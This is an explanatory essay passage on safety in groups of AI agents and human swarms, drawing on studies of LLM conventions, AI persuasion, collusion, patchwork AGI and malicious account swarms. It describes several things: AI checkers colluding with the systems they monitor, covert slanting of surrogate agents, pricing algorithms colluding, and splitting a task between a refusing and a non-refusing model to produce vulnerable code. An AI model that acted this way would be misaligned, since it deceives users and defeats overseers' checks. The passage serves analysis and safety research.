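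Groups of models can also develop habits unrelated to accuracy. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, a program paired two agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five turns, and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

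With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Since no letter was better than another, groups should have settled on each about equally often, but they settled on some much more often than others.

Ashery and colleagues found no significant preference among the ten letters in agents' first choices for two of the models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias was therefore a group-level property, one that testing a group's members individually does not reveal.

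A simpler game with two letters, M and Q, showed where such a bias can come from. Agents nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so their second choices were still balanced. On the third turn, agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This gave M a small lead, and as more agents used it, it became the safer choice for everyone else.

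So the bias existed in each agent, but only certain memories brought it out. A tester could have found it by giving a single agent those memories. Two letters and two turns allow 16 possible histories, but ten letters and five turns allow ten billion. Running the group is a much more efficient way to find out which histories actually occur.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. It took more of these agents to overturn a letter that the group tended to favour than to overturn the other one, so a group's resistance to such a minority depended on a bias that its members hadn't shown in their first choices. To find out how many such agents a group can withstand, testers have to keep adding them until the group switches.

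## How safety questions change when the system is a group

A group that a determined minority can take over is a safety problem as well as a testing problem. Rosenberg nevertheless presents human swarms as the safer way to build an intelligence greater than any person's. He set out the case in VentureBeat's *How swarm intelligence could save us from the dangers of AI* and developed it in VentureBeat's *The promise of collective superintelligence*. It has five steps:

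1. An AI more capable than people might adopt goals that harm them.
2. Developers try to give such systems human values, but they can't predict whether this will keep working.
3. A human swarm consists of people, who bring human values with them.
4. The swarm's decisions carry those values.
5. With enough people, a swarm can stay ahead of purely artificial systems, so society can have superhuman ability without the danger in step 1.

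In *New Hope For Humans In An A.I. World*, Rosenberg (2017) suggested that human swarms could be the best defence against the dangers of AI. He still wants AI companies to keep working on the values of their systems.

Many AI researchers share the worry in the first two steps of the argument. A puck swarm also has a safety advantage, because it has no plans of its own and can't do anything once its members log off. The rest of the argument depends on who those members are, what they can decide through the system and how well they perform.

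### Whose values a human swarm carries

"Human values" here means the values of whoever takes part. In the basketball study, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited paid participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for research. Recruiting this way is fine for predicting games but less suitable for deciding where a city should build an incinerator. If a minority makes up a tenth of the city, a random group of 25 residents has about a 7% chance of including nobody from that minority, and a random group of five has about a 59% chance. Swarming also requires everyone to be online at once, as Singularity University points out, which excludes people who are working at that hour.

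Organisers may not know whether every member is a person. Rosenberg and colleagues used text chat to keep their participants anonymous. In such a chat, a participant could paste in a chatbot's answers without anyone noticing.

A swarm can also serve its members well at other people's expense. In the fruit experiment, human swarms were good at finding the choice with the greatest total benefit to their members. A swarm of factory owners deciding how much waste to put in a river might be just as good at finding the best choice for the owners, but the people downstream would have no say in the decision.

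Whoever writes the question and its options limits which values can affect the answer. Rosenberg lets participants suggest options, but in the basketball study a moderator offered four bets, so a group that disapproved of gambling could not have said so in its answer. If a city asks residents to choose among four sites for an incinerator, they can't choose to recycle more instead. The early platform's "Bad question" option partly addressed this problem.

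In a conversational swarm, software also affects how people's values influence the decision. Someone who finds an option morally abhorrent but writes one short message may have less influence than an articulate supporter of it.

So step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Researchers could test step 4 by asking swarms questions where the members would gain by harming outsiders, then comparing the swarms' answers with those the members give privately. The studies of human swarms described so far measured accuracy, payouts or participants' opinions of the method, and none tested whether a swarm treats outsiders better than its members would separately.

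### Whether people can keep pace

A human swarm could decide whether to start a project like the one in which a thousand agents re-proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but it couldn't approve each step. A conversational swarm took about five minutes to predict each basketball game. In five minutes, the thousand agents wrote an average of about 5.8 million tokens, or roughly 4.4 million words. Twenty-five people each reading 250 words a minute would get through about 31,000 words in that time, less than 1% of the total, and would have no time left to discuss them.

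The evidence also doesn't suggest that human groups will remain more accurate than AI systems. Professional forecasters have almost lost their lead over AI systems on Metaculus, and neither crowds nor teams of people and AI beat the best model in the Kickstarter tournament. Rosenberg's essay relies on the gumball jar, a single question put to a 2023 model.

People have an advantage on questions about what they want. Residents know how much they would mind living near an incinerator, and a model can only estimate this. That is a good reason to have human groups choose goals, but it is a much weaker claim than step 5.

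Unanimous AI has been adding AI agents that make their own arguments, and its World Cup sessions had one agent for every four people. If swarms need such agents to compete with autonomous AI, the swarms' safety depends partly on the agents' values, which is the step 2 problem that swarms were supposed to avoid.

### The agent in every room

Surrogate agents have a lot of influence even if they only pass on other people's arguments, because there is one in every room and the same software directs them all. Small changes in opinion can change the group's answer. Suppose 27 people in six rooms discuss a basketball game. Fifteen would risk 10 points on team A, and 12 would risk 10 on team B. By the study's formula, the forecast is −0.11 and the group picks A. If three people switch from A to B, the forecast becomes +0.11 and the group picks B. To cause that switch, the agents would need to persuade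 one person in each of three rooms.

Recent experiments show that AI is good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on that person's skill.

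The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did as well as debaters with eight hours of coaching. A designer could put the same limits on surrogate agents, allowing each about three messages in a five-minute discussion, but every group would still include a participant as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The comparison isn't exact, because the conversations in the study were one-to-one and typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI was instructed to persuade.

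AI persuasion is much weaker when it has to wait for the topic to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a basic income had shifted by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The main difficulty was raising the topic. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, 40% of those with the stealth version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

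This may help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success in studies carries over to the outside world. But a surrogate agent doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up, because the organiser sets it and everyone is there to discuss it. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is a closer comparison. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the stealth campaign and half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.101.

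Telling people that the agent is an AI may not protect them from its influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI couldn't be persuaded and saw little point in arguing.

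If people treat surrogate agents the same way, it could distort the results of Thinkscape's matching engine as well as their own opinions. The engine learns which arguments are weak partly from how people push back, so if nobody challenged a bad argument because an agent made it, the engine would overrate that argument.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Surrogate agents are hard to classify as either, because every argument they pass on may be honest, but the members can't inspect the arguments that the software left out. An organiser could record both the arguments passed on and those left out, and let an outsider compare them. A stronger test would be to secretly slant the agents in some practice sessions, measure how far the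 group's answer moves and see whether anyone notices.

### Who answers for a swarm's decision

Suppose 18 of 25 members pull the puck towards an option that leads to someone being injured. Any one of the 18 can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without them. Whoever wrote the question can say that the group chose the answer, and the software company can say that it only connected people. The group's answer may not match what any member believed, as happened with the court in the discursive dilemma.

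*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar legal problem for groups of AI agents. Liability often requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an agent could have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. When several agents contribute to a harm, a court must also divide the responsibility among them. Existing law can deal with this through joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full amount from any of those responsible, but only once the court knows who they are.

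For human swarms, the simplest solution is to make the organisation that acts on the swarm's answer responsible for it, and have it name a person who can refuse to act. A hospital that uses a swarm to read scans would still need a doctor to sign the diagnosis. The doctor would be on the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, but this protects patients only if the doctor has the time and information to disagree.

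### When well-behaved agents do harm together

An AI agent is usually called aligned if it does what the person it works for wants. Hammond and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when agents interact, because aligned agents can still produce disastrous results together. They describe three ways a group can fail.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When paired, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each followed its own country's rule correctly. Copies without this training failed in 2. Newer models might check which country they were in, but agents that meet without time to agree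 on a rule could have the same problem.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean that agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Suppose five agents fish for different owners in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, the fish left after the catch double in number, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the fishing can go on forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and it runs out in the third. Each agent has followed its instructions to try to catch more for its owner, but each owner gets only 32 tonnes in all, less than the 40 that four months at 10 tonnes would have brought.

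In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on problems like this, involving fishing, grazing and pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may use less of the resource, but greater ability alone won't remove the incentive to overuse it, because an agent that takes more while the others hold back still does better for its owner in the short run.

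Collusion happens when agents cooperate when people want them to compete. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers, and by 9% across all markets with more than one seller. The programs didn't need to exchange messages, because a program that learns its rival immediately matches every price cut has little reason to cut prices.

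Safe members can also form an unsafe group when someone deliberately combines them. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Erik Jones and colleagues in which single models wrote vulnerable computer code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the work between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that didn't, the rate rose to 43%. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

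Collusion also threatens some methods for making AI safe. Developers increasingly use one AI system to check another's work, but this fails if the checker helps the system it is checking. Hammond and colleagues write that very few researchers have investigated how well such methods withstand collusion.

### General intelligence spread across many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that a group of agents might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, before any single model does. They call the result patchwork AGI. They reason that AI agents have uneven skills, and that cheap specialists are often better value than one model that can do everything. Standard protocols now let agents find and hire one another, so an orchestrator can give each part of a job to the agent that does it best,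 and the network could then do things that none of its members can do alone.

This might happen without anyone noticing, because developers test their own models and no one tests the network. It could also happen suddenly, if someone introduced a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and watching for stable clusters of agents that work closely together. But the information needed for this would be divided among many companies.

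Their example is a financial report that several agents produce together. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, financial analysis was the only task on which teams did much better than single agents, so those experiments don't suggest that connecting agents produces general ability. Single models have also become much more capable since December 2025, which makes it less likely that a patchwork will reach general ability first. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) rejects a related argument, that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent because human societies solve problems that no individual can.

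The argument still matters if AGI comes from a single model, because such models will also work in groups. Its picture of humans in the loop also differs from Rosenberg's. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a network of agents that sets its own objectives and hires people for narrow jobs, such as physical work or specialist advice. People would work throughout such a system without controlling any level of it.

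Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The agents would trade in a "sandbox", an economy partly or wholly separate from the human one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that a fully open sandbox would be no different from letting agents take part in the existing economy. They therefore want people to verify what agents do before it affects the real world. That would bring back the problem of pace, unless people checked only the most consequential actions.

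### Swarms that pretend to be a public

A group of agents can also work as intended and still do harm, because the person running it means harm. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The accounts need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms, and one operator could run thousands of them. "Swarm" has a looser meaning here than in biology, since a central program may coordinate the accounts.

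The main danger they describe is a false consensus. Suppose 100 people comment on a proposal, 40 for and 60 against. If an operator adds 50 invented supporters, 90 of the 150 comments, or 60%, are in favour. Anyone who treats these as 150 separate opinions will be badly misled, because 50 come from one source. The invented comments undermine the independence that makes crowds wise, and they are harder to detect than those of older bots because the accounts don't repeat the same text.

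In the naming game, a committed minority could overturn the whole group's convention, but the agents remembered far less than people do. Schroeder and colleagues themselves report that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They present the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. The stealth chatbot's small effect is another reason for caution, although that study tested one assistant's arguments, not the impression that many other people agree.

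One proposal is for platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. Genuine campaigners also coordinate, so detectors could often flag them by mistake. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to malicious swarms, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of genuine accounts. Of every 10,000 accounts, it would flag 90 malicious ones and 198 genuine ones. Such a detector could help choose which accounts to investigate, but it shouldn't ban them automatically.

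### Whether a group is safer

Groups may also be safer than single systems, because members can catch one another's mistakes and no single system has all the power. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that AI capabilities should be widely available, while many safety researchers would prefer a few tightly controlled models.

Having several members check the same work helps less when they miss the same mistakes. Suppose four agents check a piece of work, and each misses 10% of dangerous mistakes. If they err independently, one mistake in 10,000 gets past all four. But if they run on the same model, and half of the mistakes each one misses are ones they all miss, about one in 20 gets through, 500 times as many. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect their four proposed layers to be robust in combination if the layers' failures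 are largely uncorrelated.

Tomašev and colleagues also note that copies of one model may have fewer conflicts with one another. But the similarity that makes agents easy to coordinate also makes them worse at checking one another. Designers could use copies for the work and different models, with different information, for the checks. Hammond and colleagues add that developers often rely on the same tools and processes, so systems from different companies may still fail together.

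Having many agents doesn't necessarily spread power either, since one company may own them all. Naam's argument is about having many owners, which does limit what any one of them can do. But more owners also means more conflicting goals, as with the fish, and wider access helps anyone who wants to run a malicious swarm. Whether plural AI is safer therefore depends on which danger is greater, a few owners who abuse their power or many who can't agree on limits. Knowing the number of agents and the accuracy of their answers isn't enough to decide this.

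### What stays the same, what changes and what is new

Most of the questions that people ask about a single AI system still apply to a group, but some need a different kind of answer:

| | Question | What a group requires |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Does each agent do what its owner wants? | The usual tests, for every type of agent |
| Same | Could someone misuse an agent? | The usual safeguards |
| Changed | What can the system do? | Tests of agents in combination |
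| Changed | Who is responsible? | A named person or organisation for the joint result |
| Changed | Can people stop it? | A way to stop the interaction as well as each agent |
| New | Do the members share blind spots? | A comparison of their mistakes |
| New | Do they cooperate when they should compete or check? | Tests over repeated encounters |
| New | Who controls what members hear from one another? | A record of what the software passes on and leaves out |
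| New | Are the members who they seem to be? | Checks on identity and independence |

A group of agents is harder to stop than a single agent. If a company switches off one of its agents, another may take over the task, and agents that belong to other companies will keep running. Hammond and colleagues point to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. An exchange can do this because every trade passes through it. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet have no such common point, so someone would have to build one in advance.
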